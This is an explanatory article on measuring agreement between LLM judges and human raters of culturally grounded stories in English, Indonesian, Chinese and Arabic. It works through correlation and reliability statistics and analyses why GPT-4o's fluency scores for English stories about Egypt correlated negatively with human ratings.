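# Agreement between LLM judges and human raters of stories across languages, and why correlations can turn negative

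## How agreement between a model judge and human raters is measured

An LLM judge is a large language model that researchers prompt to score or compare texts, such as short stories, in place of a human rater. Other language models often wrote the texts. The judge's scores are useful only if they resemble the ratings people would have given, so researchers usually collect human ratings for some of the same texts and correlate the two. A correlation near 1 means that the judge gives higher scores to the stories that people also rate higher. A correlation near 0 means that the judge's scores are little help in predicting human ratings, and a negative correlation means that the judge tends to give higher scores to the stories that people rate lower.

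In *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, score stories set in Indonesia, China and Egypt. The correlations between GPT-4o's scores and those of human raters were between 0.7 and 0.9 for stories in each country's own language, but −0.6 for the fluency of English stories set in Egypt. Researchers often attribute weak judging to low-resource languages, which have little text and labelled data for training models, but English has an abundance of both.

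### What the judge does

Tonga and colleagues wrote one prompt for each quality to be scored. Each prompt names the quality, includes the story, and describes what each score from 10 down to 1 means. On fluency, a 10 means no grammatical errors, awkward phrasing or needless repetition. An 8 allows a few small slips, a 5 means several errors that slightly hinder reading, and a 1 means the text is unreadable. The prompt ends with an instruction to give only the score, which GPT-4o generates as a continuation of the text. The human raters, two for each country, worked from the same prompts, so different written instructions cannot explain why they and GPT-4o disagreed.

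In *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) told their judges to write a short analysis before giving a rating. They also compared single answers with averages over ten. A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so the same judge can give a story a 7 on one run and an 8 on the next. *Rating Roulette* (2025) measures this variation directly by treating repeated runs of one judge as separate raters. On a 1–10 scale, averaging ten GPT-4o answers cut the rate of tied scores from 0.27 to 0.05. The typical correlation with human ratings, among texts by the same writer model, rose only from 0.35 to 0.38, so random variation in the judge's answers evidently accounted for only a small part of the disagreement.

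The choice of scale also has some effect on agreement. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked twelve graduate students and six models to rate 150 items on three scales. Agreement between the average human score and the average model score was 0.853 on a 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10. The items came from six benchmarks, none of which used stories, and on one benchmark the 0–10 scale gave the highest agreement. A 0–10 scale may lower agreement a little, but a drop of 0.05 is far too small to turn a correlation negative.

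Some rubrics are much coarser. In *Culturally-Nuanced Story Generation for Reasoning in Low-Resource Languages* (2025), which covers Javanese and Sundanese, human raters scored fluency and coherence from 0 to 5 but answered only yes or no on cultural relevance. A yes/no answer cannot separate a slightly generic story from a deeply authentic one, so the result is hard to compare with a correlation on a ten-point scale.

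Researchers accept these complications mostly because human rating is slow and expensive. Older automatic measures also judge stories poorly. Measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words that a text shares with a reference text, as Yang and Jin (2024) explain in *What Makes a Good Story and How Can We Measure It?* But a request for a story about a wedding has no single correct answer to use as the reference, and word overlap matches human judgement poorly anyway. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) says that LLM judges have spread because they are fast and cheap and have a reputation for correlating highly with human ratings. That reputation is based largely on tests in English.

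### Cultural relevance, fluency and coherence

The three qualities that Tonga and colleagues asked about are easy to confuse. Cultural relevance is how accurately a story reflects the customs, values and norms of the place it is set in. Fluency covers grammar, sentence structure, word choice and readability. Coherence is the logical flow of the story and the consistency of its events and its characters' actions. Here is an invented example, five sentences long like the stories in their study:

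> At sunset in Cairo, Mona's family broke the Ramadan fast with dates and apricot juice. Her brother Karim passed her the bread. He had been working in Kuwait since the spring and would not be home until the feast. After the meal, Mona lit the lantern that she planned to buy the next day. The children carried it down into the street, singing.

The sentences are fluent, and the dates, the apricot juice and the lantern fit Ramadan in Egypt. But the story is incoherent, because Karim is in two countries at once and Mona lights a lantern she does not own. A rater following the rubric might give it a 9 or 10 for fluency, about the same for cultural relevance, and a 3 for coherence.

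Yang and Jin describe fluency as a property of individual sentences and note that raters of coherence usually ignore grammar and spelling mistakes. If someone repaired the plot but got half the verb endings wrong, the coherence score should rise and the fluency score should fall. If the plot and grammar were sound but the family broke the Ramadan fast at noon, only the cultural relevance score should fall. A rater who knew nothing about Ramadan could miss that mistake and still judge the English well.

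### Pearson's correlation, worked by hand

The correlations in *LLMs as Cultural Archives* are Pearson correlations, written r. Let hᵢ be the human rating of story i minus the average human rating, and let jᵢ be the judge's score for the same story minus the judge's average. Then

$$r = \frac{\sum h_i \, j_i}{\sqrt{\sum h_i^2 \, \sum j_i^2}}$$

Each story adds one product to the numerator. The product is positive if both raters score the story above their own average or both score it below, and negative if one scores it above and the other below. Dividing by the denominator keeps r between −1 and 1.

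Suppose people rate four stories 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the judge gives them 7, 7.5, 8 and 8.5. The human ratings average 5, with deviations of −3, −1, 1 and 3. The judge's ratings average 7.75, with deviations of −0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75. Multiplying the two deviations for each story gives 2.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 2.25, which add up to 5. The squared deviations add up to 20 for the humans and 1.25 for the judge, and the square root of 20 × 1.25 is also 5. So r = 5/5 = 1, a perfect correlation.

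But the judge gave a 7 to a story that people rated 2. Its average score is 2.75 points above the human average, a difference called the score bias. Pearson's r doesn't reflect this bias, because the formula first subtracts each rater's average. The formula also divides by the spread of each rater's scores, so r doesn't reflect that the best and worst stories were six points apart in the human ratings but only 1.5 points apart in the judge's.

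If the judge's scores are reversed, so that the same four stories get 8.5, 8, 7.5 and 7, every product changes sign, the top line becomes −5, and r = −1. The score bias is still 2.75, because an average does not depend on which story received which score. A judge that scores stories far too high can therefore have a correlation of either 1 or −1 with human raters, so a study needs both the correlation and the score bias. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, reports the average difference between judge and human scores alongside its correlations.

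Researchers attach verbal labels to values of r, and the labels vary. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses "very strong" for 0.80 and above, "moderate" for 0.30 to 0.59, and "no correlation" for 0 to 0.09. It has no label for negative values.

The human–human correlation, calculated the same way between two people who rated the same stories, is a more informative yardstick. If two native readers correlate at only 0.3, nobody should expect a judge to correlate with either of them at 0.9. A correlation moves towards zero when either set of scores contains random error (attenuation) or when the stories hardly differ in quality (range restriction).

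### The other agreement statistics

Spearman's correlation replaces every score with its rank and then computes Pearson's r on the ranks. It measures how consistently the judge's scores rise with the human scores, whether or not the relationship is linear. Kendall's correlation compares stories two at a time. It is the number of pairs that the judge and the humans put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. The common version, tau-b, also adjusts for ties. If a judge ranks four stories as people do except for swapping the middle two, Kendall's correlation is 0.67 and Spearman's is 0.80, so the two values are not directly comparable.

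Cohen's kappa measures how often two raters choose exactly the same score or label, corrected for the matches expected by chance. The correction can be large. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study in which judge and experts agreed on 80 per cent of cases but kappa was only 0.59, which implies that they would have agreed on about half by chance. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, so it suits long rating scales better.

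Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) prefers it to Pearson's r and kappa partly because it works with missing ratings and different kinds of scale.

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the stories, rather than from differences between the raters and leftover error. Its two main forms are consistency, which ignores any gap between the raters' averages, and absolute agreement, which counts that gap as error.

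The table shows all of these for two judges scoring the four stories that people rated 2, 4, 6 and 8. One invented judge adds exactly two points to every human rating, and the other is the judge from the worked example.

| Statistic | Judge gives 4, 6, 8, 10 | Judge gives 7, 7.5, 8, 8.5 | Penalises a difference in level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score bias | 2.00 | 2.75 | It is the difference |
| Pearson | 1.00 | 1.00 | No |
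| Spearman | 1.00 | 1.00 | No |
| Kendall | 1.00 | 1.00 | No |
| ICC, consistency | 1.00 | 0.47 | No |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.77 | 0.24 | Yes |
| Krippendorff's alpha (interval) | 0.71 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Cohen's kappa (unweighted) | −0.23 | −0.07 | Yes |

The second judge has a perfect correlation but an alpha of zero on the same data. Its consistency ICC is only 0.47 because that statistic, unlike Pearson's r, is affected by the judge's narrow spread of scores. Unweighted kappa is below zero in both columns because neither judge ever matches the human score exactly, and it is lower for the first judge than for the second. Kappa can therefore be negative even when a judge ranks the stories in the same order as the human raters.

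Comparing the consistency and absolute-agreement forms of ICC is a quick test for score bias. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, show that a higher value for consistency than for absolute agreement points to a systematic difference between raters. The form a paper says it uses should be checked against its formula, however. *DV-World* (2026) describes its ICC as a measure of absolute agreement, but its formula has no term for the difference between raters' averages, so a judge that added two points to every human rating would still get an ICC of 1.

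How much the level of the scores matters depends on what they are used for. Picking the best three stories out of fifty requires only the right order, but reporting that a model's stories average 8.4 for fluency, or rejecting every story below 6, also requires the right level. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, reports correlations for ranking systems, the average size of the judge's errors for distance from the human scale, and kappa for agreement on what passes. It also reports the reliability of the human graders as the upper limit for any judge.

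### Stories or systems

A correlation also depends on what counts as one data point. In a story-level correlation, each point is one story, while in a system-level correlation, each point is the average score of one story-writing model or setup. The invented ratings below are for three models that wrote three stories each.

| Writer model | Human ratings | Judge's scores | Human average | Judge's average |
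|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 4, 5 | 6, 5, 4 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 5, 6, 7 | 7, 6, 5 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 7, 8, 9 | 8, 7, 6 | 8 | 7 |

The judge's average scores put the models in the same order as the human averages, so the system-level correlation is 1. Across all nine stories, the correlation is 0.32. Within each model's three stories, it is −1, because the judge ranks them in the reverse of the human order.

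Real judges show a milder form of the same gap. Across 30 evaluation datasets, covering summaries, translations and dialogue as well as stories, Gao and colleagues found that GPT-4o's system-level correlation with human ratings averaged about 0.91 when it scored texts on a 1–10 scale, while its correlation among texts by the same system averaged 0.35. System-level correlation tends to be higher because averaging over many texts cancels much of the error in individual scores, and because the systems in such datasets often differ a good deal in quality. The high figure therefore supports using the judge to rank models but gives little reason to trust its score for any one story.

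A weakness of system-level correlations is that they rest on few points, since a typical dataset has hundreds of texts but only five to sixteen systems. Gao and colleagues tested how well different correlation measures distinguished good automatic evaluators from bad ones, and how stable the resulting rankings were. Correlations over all texts at once did best overall, and system-level correlations did worst. Gao and colleagues also criticize some studies for not making clear which kind of correlation they used. Tonga and colleagues do not say whether their points are stories or averages, so a reader cannot tell from the −0.6 alone whether GPT-4o misordered individual stories or the models that wrote them.

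### Low-resource languages

*The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) provides the usual definition of a low-resource language. It sorts the world's languages into six classes, numbered 0 to 5, by counting each language's Wikipedia pages and its labelled datasets in two large catalogues. Class 0 contains 2,191 languages, 88 per cent of the total, with almost no data for a model to learn from. Class 5 contains seven, including English, Spanish and Japanese. Class 3 languages, such as Indonesian, have a strong presence on the web but too little labelled data.

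*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings*, a survey of 33 papers, treats languages in classes 0 to 3 as low-resource, including Indonesian. This cutoff is rough, by the survey's own account, because the classes predate large language models and current models already give class 3 languages such as Indonesian and Thai substantial support. Tonga and colleagues describe the cultures they studied, including Indonesia's, as "high(er)-resource". Judging Indonesian stories well is much easier for a model than judging Yorùbá stories well, although both languages count as low-resource under the survey's definition.

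### The story's language, its culture and the judge's best language

Discussions of multilingual judging often conflate the language of the story, the culture it depicts, and the language the judge knows best. The story about Mona is in English and depicts Egypt. Translating it into Arabic would make it a native-language story, meaning one in a main language of the country it is about, without changing the culture it depicts. The translation would change how well a judge whose best language is English can assess the grammar. It may or may not change how well that judge can assess the customs, and the same survey treats linguistic and cultural competence as abilities that can vary independently.

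Before turning to stories, Tonga and colleagues had GPT-4o generate statements about everyday life in several countries, such as what people do before a wedding, in English and in the local language. Native annotators marked which statements were specific to the country. For Egypt, they marked 56.9 per cent of the English statements as specific but only 13.4 per cent of the Arabic ones, so GPT-4o could evidently express far more about Egypt in English than in Arabic. For Indonesia, the figures were almost equal, at 40.0 per cent in English and 42.1 per cent in the local language.

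That result makes the correlation of −0.6 harder to explain. GPT-4o produced more specifically Egyptian material in English, a class 5 language, than in Arabic, yet its fluency scores for the English stories about Egypt still correlated negatively with the human ratings. A shortage of training data in English cannot be the reason. The culture, the human raters and the narrow range of quality among the stories remain possible causes.

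## Stories about Indonesia, China and Egypt in English and in native languages

Tonga and colleagues collected story ratings to test whether cultural knowledge taken from a large model helps smaller models write better stories. They measured success mainly by human ratings and used GPT-4o's scores as a supplement. They compared the two in one paragraph of the main text and put the full tables in an appendix. *AI models are becoming cultural archives* (2026), an article from MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university where Junior Tonga is a doctoral student, covers the rest of the work but leaves out this comparison.

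### How the models wrote the stories

The cultural knowledge came from if–then statements about everyday life that GPT-4o wrote. Tonga and colleagues asked the model to continue each statement with what people would do next, and to fill in the steps between. They then joined the statements into chains, which together form what they call a cultural commonsense knowledge graph. An invented chain about an Egyptian wedding might run: if a man wants to marry, he visits the woman's family; if the family accepts him, the two sides agree on the gold he will give her; if they agree, the families hold an engagement party. According to MBZUAI, chains are better than isolated facts because much of a culture lies in the order of actions and in what people expect to happen next.

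For comparison, they used Mango, an older collection of single facts about cultures. Nguyen, Razniewski and Weikum's *Cultural Commonsense Knowledge for Intercultural Dialogues* (2024) describes how Mango's makers generated the facts with GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, and then consolidated them to reduce repetition. Mango contains 167,000 statements covering 11,000 cultures, according to the project page, the Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *Commonsense Knowledge*.

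Three small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters wrote the stories: Llama 3.1 8B from Meta, Qwen2.5 7B from Alibaba and Gemma 2 9B from Google. Tonga and colleagues prompted them for a five-sentence story about a given subtopic, set in a given country and written in a given language. They drew 25 subtopics at random from a list of 65 that includes breakfast, wedding dowries, punctuality and the clothes mourners wear. Each model wrote from the request alone, from the request plus five facts from Mango, and from the request plus one chain from the graph. A search program picked the facts and chains closest in meaning to the task.

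The models wrote the English stories directly in English. The native-language stories were in Indonesian, Chinese and Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety that Arab countries share. Egyptians learn this variety at school and speak Egyptian Arabic at home, so "native language" is a looser description for Egypt than for China or Indonesia.

Twenty-five subtopics, three models and three setups make 225 stories for each country in each language, or 1,350 in all. Tonga and colleagues don't say how many of these the raters scored.

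### Who rated them, and on what scale

The two raters for each country had to be native speakers of the local language, be proficient in English, have lived in the country for at least ten years, and know its culture well. Both of a rater's parents had to be natives of the same country and live there. Raters needed at least a senior high school education, but all ten in the wider project, which also covered Japan and England, had at least a bachelor's degree.

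These rules make the raters well qualified to judge whether a story describes an Egyptian wedding accurately, but they don't require raters to be native English speakers. The fluency ratings for the English stories therefore came from people who probably learned English as an additional language. Such readers may well notice clumsy prose, but they may disagree with one another, and with GPT-4o, about small matters of idiom.

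To catch careless work, Tonga and colleagues hid five items with known answers in each set and required raters to get at least four right. That check suits the project's other task, labelling statements from the graph, better than rating stories, because a story has no single correct fluency score. The work took raters about three hours on average. If that time had covered all 450 stories about one country, a rater would have had 24 seconds to read each story and score it three times. It seems more likely that the raters scored a sample, or that the three hours refer to the graph task.

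On the shared rubric for cultural relevance, a 10 means all customs, language, behaviour and references are accurate. A 7 means the story mostly fits the culture but has details a native reader would find imprecise. A 5 means the story mixes accurate and inaccurate elements, some of them generic, and a 1 means it doesn't reflect the intended culture at all. For coherence, a 10 requires a logical flow with clear causes and effects, an 8 allows small inconsistencies, a 5 means the main ideas are understandable despite noticeable inconsistencies, and a 1 means the story is disjointed and makes no sense. The rubrics for fluency and coherence also state which language the story should be in, but not how to score a story in the wrong language.

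### The correlations

The table compares the correlation between the two human raters with the correlation between GPT-4o and the raters. Tonga and colleagues rounded all values to one decimal place.

| Stories | Relevance, human–human | Relevance, judge–human | Fluency, human–human | Fluency, judge–human | Coherence, human–human | Coherence, judge–human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, in Indonesian | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
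| Indonesia, in English | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| China, in Chinese | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| China, in English | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Egypt, in Modern Standard Arabic | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Egypt, in English | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

Both negative values are for English stories about Egypt. The Modern Standard Arabic stories had the highest agreement of the six sets, at 0.9 throughout. The same two raters therefore agreed almost perfectly with each other and with GPT-4o about Arabic fluency, but not at all about English fluency.

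The native-language results also count against a shortage of training data as the explanation. If a shortage lowered the correlations, they should have been lower in Indonesian than in Chinese, which has far more text and labelled data. But GPT-4o's correlations were identical in the two languages on all three criteria. This test is limited because Tonga and colleagues deliberately chose "high(er)-resource" cultures, partly because they could find qualified raters and partly because they assumed that models already knew a good deal about these cultures. They did not test a language such as Yorùbá, so the results can't be extended to it.

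The main text averages the correlations over the three countries, which makes the Egyptian result easy to miss. For fluency in English, it reports a correlation of −0.1 between GPT-4o's scores and the human ratings, which suggests that the two were almost unrelated. That was true for Indonesia and China, where the correlation was 0.1, but for Egypt it was −0.6.

Tonga and colleagues observe that GPT-4o's ratings agree with people's where people agree with each other. This holds for all the native-language stories and for the English stories about Indonesia, where both kinds of correlation are low. It does not hold for the English stories about China, where the two Chinese raters correlated at 0.6 on fluency and 0.7 on coherence, but GPT-4o correlated with them at only 0.1 on both. The gap is smaller for cultural relevance, where the raters correlated at 0.9 on the English stories about both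 China and Egypt, and GPT-4o correlated with them at 0.5 and 0.4 respectively. Disagreement among the raters can account for some of the low English values, but GPT-4o's scores also failed to reflect differences that two people could both see.

### The score levels

The next table shows GPT-4o's score bias. It gives average fluency scores for stories that Llama and Gemma wrote with facts from Mango.

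| Country | Writer | English, humans | English, GPT-4o | Native language, humans | Native language, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Llama | 8.4 | 6.6 | 3.2 | 6.9 |
| China | Gemma | 9.0 | 8.0 | 7.4 | 8.6 |
| Indonesia | Llama | 8.3 | 6.9 | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Indonesia | Gemma | 8.5 | 7.8 | 7.2 | 8.9 |
| Egypt | Llama | 9.1 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Egypt | Gemma | 8.6 | 7.7 | 5.2 | 5.0 |

The largest gap is for Llama's Chinese stories, which the human raters gave 3.2 for fluency and GPT-4o gave 6.9. On the rubric, a 3 means frequent grammatical errors and serious problems with readability, while a 7 means mostly fluent prose with the occasional awkward sentence. GPT-4o scored Llama's Chinese slightly above its English, but the human raters scored the English more than five points higher. Chinese, Indonesian and Arabic are not among the eight languages that Meta lists as supported by Llama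 3.1, so the low human score is unsurprising.

The judge–human correlation for Chinese fluency was still 0.8. GPT-4o, like the raters, scored Llama's Chinese below Gemma's, but a cutoff of 6 on its scores would have let the average Llama story through.

A judge that is too generous towards weak writing would be a familiar problem, and *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026) offers a partial parallel. The paper compares a judge with human raters on translations into four Arabic dialects, including Egyptian. The average gap on adequacy and fluency was mostly below one point, but it was somewhat larger for Qwen3-8B, which translated worse than the other two models. The comparison covers only the size of the gap, so it doesn't show whether the judge scored too high or too low. Llama's Arabic stories don't fit the pattern of generosity towards weak writing.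 They were the weakest in the table, and GPT-4o and the raters both gave them 1.8, perhaps because any judge would notice text that poor.

In the table, GPT-4o's average fluency scores for the English stories are all lower than the human raters', by 0.7 to 1.9 points. The gap was larger for coherence, at 2.4 to 3.8 points for the English stories that Qwen and Gemma wrote with Mango facts. The raters gave Gemma's stories about Egypt an average of 8.6 for coherence, which on the rubric means small inconsistencies at most, and GPT-4o gave them 4.8. For cultural relevance, GPT-4o's averages for the same two models were within 0.8 points of the raters', but it was much less accurate about which stories deserved higher scores, with correlations of only 0.4 and 0.5.

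The averages also varied more for the Arabic stories than for the English ones. The Arabic fluency averages in the table are 1.8 and 5.2, while all nine human averages for English stories about Egypt, across every model and setup, lie between 8.5 and 9.1. When nearly all the stories are good, a judge has much smaller differences in quality to detect.

GPT-4o ranked the three models in the reverse of the human order. With Mango facts, the human raters scored fluency at 9.1 for Llama, 8.9 for Qwen and 8.6 for Gemma, while GPT-4o gave them 7.2, 7.5 and 7.7. The human averages span only half a point, so a few different ratings could have changed their order.

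### What GPT-4o would have concluded about the graph

These disagreements affect the study's main finding. Human raters scored the English stories written with a chain from the graph higher than those written with no added knowledge, on every criterion and for every model and country. Averaged over the nine model-country pairs, cultural relevance rose by about 1.1 points, coherence by 0.6 and fluency by 0.3.

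GPT-4o saw almost none of the coherence gain in the English stories about Indonesia:

| Writer | Humans, no added knowledge | Humans, with a chain | GPT-4o, no added knowledge | GPT-4o, with a chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 7.7 | 8.3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Qwen | 7.2 | 7.9 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| Gemma | 8.4 | 8.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

For Gemma's English stories about Egypt, the average human rating for coherence rose from 8.4 to 8.7 with a chain, while GPT-4o's fell from 5.5 to 5.2. A team using GPT-4o as the only judge would have reported that the chains did not improve coherence in these cases.

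Such a team might not have been wrong. The two Indonesian raters' scores for the coherence of the English stories correlated at only 0.2, so their averages are an unreliable standard, and Tonga and colleagues give no confidence intervals to show whether a gain of half a point could be due to chance. The graph's results are at least more reliable for cultural relevance, where the raters of the stories about China and Egypt agreed closely.

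GPT-4o supplied the chains and then judged the stories that used them, so its scores might have been biased towards its own material. The coherence scores show no sign of this. If anything, GPT-4o's scores favoured the chains less than the human raters' scores did.

### The two explanations

Tonga and colleagues suggest, but did not test, two reasons for the weak and negative English correlations. First, tastes differ, so a rater who likes concise, direct English will score the same story differently from one who likes elaborate description. Second, expressions tied to a culture or tradition often sound more natural in the native language. In English, they may lose nuance or seem unidiomatic, and raters may then differ about how fluent or coherent the story is.

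Differing tastes in English prose would explain why the two Egyptian raters' fluency scores had a correlation of 0.0, but they less easily explain GPT-4o's correlation of −0.6 with those raters. If one rater preferred plain prose, the other preferred ornate prose, and GPT-4o also scored ornate prose higher, its agreement with the second rater would largely cancel its disagreement with the first. For the correlation to fall far below zero, GPT-4o's scores would have to conflict with both raters' tastes, or conflict very strongly with one rater's and hardly match the other's. That is possible, but it requires a more specific assumption than that tastes vary.

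This would be fairly easy to test directly by measuring sentence length and the amount of description in each story, then checking whether each rater's scores, and GPT-4o's, rise or fall with them.

The human averages for Egypt don't fit the second explanation well. If Egyptian customs made English prose sound less natural to the raters, stories with more Egyptian material should have scored lower on fluency. Adding a chain from the graph raised the cultural relevance of Llama's English stories from 6.3 to 8.7, of Qwen's from 7.0 to 8.9 and of Gemma's from 6.5 to 7.8. Fluency also rose slightly for all three, from 8.9 to 9.1, 8.9 to 9.0 and 8.5 to 8.8 respectively. These are averages, so clumsy renderings of Egyptian terms may still have made individual stories less fluent. A story can also become more Egyptian by describing a custom in plain English, without terms that are hard to translate.

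The Arabic stories are in Modern Standard Arabic, but many words for Egyptian foods, jokes and wedding customs belong to spoken Egyptian Arabic. The stories may therefore also sound a little unlike the way Egyptians talk about these things. The raters still agreed at 0.9 on the stories' fluency, but it is not known whether they would have agreed as well on stories in Egyptian Arabic.

### Missing details

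Tonga and colleagues don't say how many stories each correlation covers or give a confidence interval, so the margin of error for the −0.6 is unknown. They also don't say whether they averaged the two raters' scores before computing the correlation or computed a correlation for each rater and averaged the results. These methods can give noticeably different figures when the raters disagree as much as the Egyptian pair did.

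The published averages suggest that the reported values are story-level correlations. For the English stories about China with Mango facts, the human fluency averages were 8.4 for Llama, 8.9 for Qwen and 9.0 for Gemma, and GPT-4o's were 6.6, 8.1 and 8.0. These three pairs of averages correlate at 0.98, while the reported correlation is 0.1. This evidence is not conclusive because it covers only three of the nine combinations of writer and setup, and the other six could in principle lower a system-level correlation.

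GPT-4o was also the only judge. Tonga and colleagues compared it with Llama 3.3 70B when choosing a model to generate the graph, but they did not use Llama to score the stories. A second judge would have helped to show whether the negative value was specific to GPT-4o or whether any judge would have agreed poorly with these raters on these stories.

### Newer judges on Egyptian material

Tonga and colleagues presented the study in March 2026 at a computational linguistics conference in Rabat. Nobody appears to have repeated the story ratings with a newer LLM judge. The closest later work tests judges on other kinds of text about Egypt and its neighbours.

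*Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) compares five judges with human experts on 103 prompts, 70 in Egyptian Arabic and 33 in Iraqi Arabic. The experts wrote grading criteria for each prompt. GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, came closest to their grades, with an average gap of about 10 percentage points and almost no tendency to score too high or too low. The other four were systematically lenient. All five graded cultural tasks less accurately than linguistic ones, whereas GPT-4o did best on cultural relevance when it scored English stories. These results don't conflict, because the first measures how far grades on Arabic answers were from the experts' grades, and the second measures agreement on the ordering of English stories. But they suggest that the low fluency correlations in English don't reflect a general difficulty with judging language.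 GPT-5.4's small average gap also doesn't show how well it would rank five-sentence stories that are nearly all fluent.

The most relevant comparison, in *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026), covers both English and Arabic. Native Arabic speakers from Egypt, Syria, Morocco, the United Arab Emirates and Tunisia rated twenty training-data samples from each country for cultural appropriateness, general quality and literacy. Their ratings had a high Spearman correlation with the machine's scores in both languages, so English text and Arab raters don't by themselves produce a negative correlation. The result is weaker evidence about Egypt in particular, because the correlations pool all five countries. The twenty Egyptian samples could have a negative correlation without lowering the overall figure very much.

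## How a correlation of −0.6 can arise

For stories about Egypt, GPT-4o's fluency scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.9 in Arabic and −0.6 in English, although the rubric and the raters were the same. The difference might come from random error in the ratings, a narrow range of quality among the English stories, a reversed ranking of the three writer models, or chance. Each explanation has a formula that yields predictions, and the published figures are detailed enough to test most of them.

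### Noisy raters

The two Egyptian raters' fluency scores for the English stories correlated at 0.0, so perhaps their ratings were mostly noise. Classical test theory, the standard statistical account of error in test scores, treats each score as a true value plus a random error. The reliability of a set of scores is the share of their variance (the average squared distance from the mean) that comes from the true values. If the errors in the two sets of scores are independent of each other and of the true values, then

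$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{R_J \, R_H}$$

where R_J is the reliability of the judge's scores and R_H that of the human ratings. The psychologist Charles Spearman published this attenuation formula in 1904. Random errors make both sets of scores more spread out, which enlarges the denominator of Pearson's r. They add nothing to the numerator on average, because an error that pushes a human rating up is as likely to meet a high judge's score as a low one.

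Suppose the true correlation is 0.9 and the judge's reliability is also 0.9. The observed correlation is then 0.60 if human reliability is 0.5, 0.27 if it is 0.1, and zero if it is zero. Because the square root of the two reliabilities' product is never negative, random error can shrink a positive correlation to zero but cannot make it negative, except by chance in a small sample.

The formula also implies that even a flawless judge cannot correlate with human ratings more strongly, in either direction, than the square root of the ratings' reliability. For the average of two equally good raters, the Spearman–Brown formula estimates that reliability as 2r/(1 + r), where r is the correlation between the two raters. The next table applies it to the fluency correlations from Tonga and colleagues, assuming that they compared GPT-4o with the average of the two raters.

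| Stories | Human–human correlation | Reliability of the average | Ceiling for any judge | GPT-4o's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, in Arabic | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.9 |
| China, in English | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.1 |
| Indonesia, in English | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.1 |
| Egypt, in English | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.6 |

Noise could account for a good part of the low Indonesian correlation but very little of the Chinese one, since dividing 0.1 by the ceiling of 0.87 raises it only to about 0.12. The Egyptian correlation of −0.6 is far stronger than its ceiling allows. A correlation that strong would require the two human raters to correlate at 0.22 or more, even if the true correlation were −1 and GPT-4o's scores contained no error. The raters' reported correlation is 0.0, and rounding can't explain the gap, because even 0.05, the most that rounds to 0.0, gives a ceiling of only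 0.31.

So if the −0.6 is not a fluke, the errors cannot all be independent. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* works out what happens when some of the error is common to both variables. In its model, each measurement contains a true value, an error of its own and a shared error, which may enter the two measurements with the same sign or with opposite signs. The covariance, which is the numerator of Pearson's r divided by the number of data points, then becomes

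$$\operatorname{cov}(x, y) = \operatorname{cov}(x_0, y_0) \pm \sigma_c^2$$

where x₀ and y₀ are the true values and σ_c² is the variance of the shared error. With a minus sign and a large enough shared error, two variables that truly rise together will appear to move in opposite directions.

In a study of stories, ornate description could act as a shared error with opposite signs if it raised a rater's fluency score and lowered GPT-4o's. Tonga and colleagues suggest a difference in taste of this kind, but their reported correlation of −0.6 limits how much GPT-4o could have agreed with either rater. If the two raters' scores are uncorrelated and equally spread out, a correlation of −0.6 with their average means that GPT-4o's correlations with the individual raters average −0.42. Both could be −0.42, or one could be −0.85 and the other 0, but neither can be higher than 0.14. If Tonga and colleagues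 instead got −0.6 by averaging two separate correlations, then under the same assumptions GPT-4o must have disagreed with both raters, with correlations of −0.23 or lower.

### A narrow range of quality

The nine average human fluency ratings for English stories about Egypt range only from 8.5 to 9.1. The Arabic averages range from about 1.6 to 5.4, a spread more than six times as wide.

A narrow range weakens a correlation because the judge's errors stay the same size while the differences it has to detect get smaller. Telling a 2 from a 9 is easy even for a careless reader. Telling an 8.8 from a 9.0 is not. The American psychologist Robert Thorndike treated the problem in his work on selecting people for jobs, where employers see the later performance only of the applicants they hired. If r is the correlation over the full range, and u is the standard deviation in the narrow group divided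 by the standard deviation in the full one, the correlation in the narrow group is

$$r_u = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2 u^2}}$$

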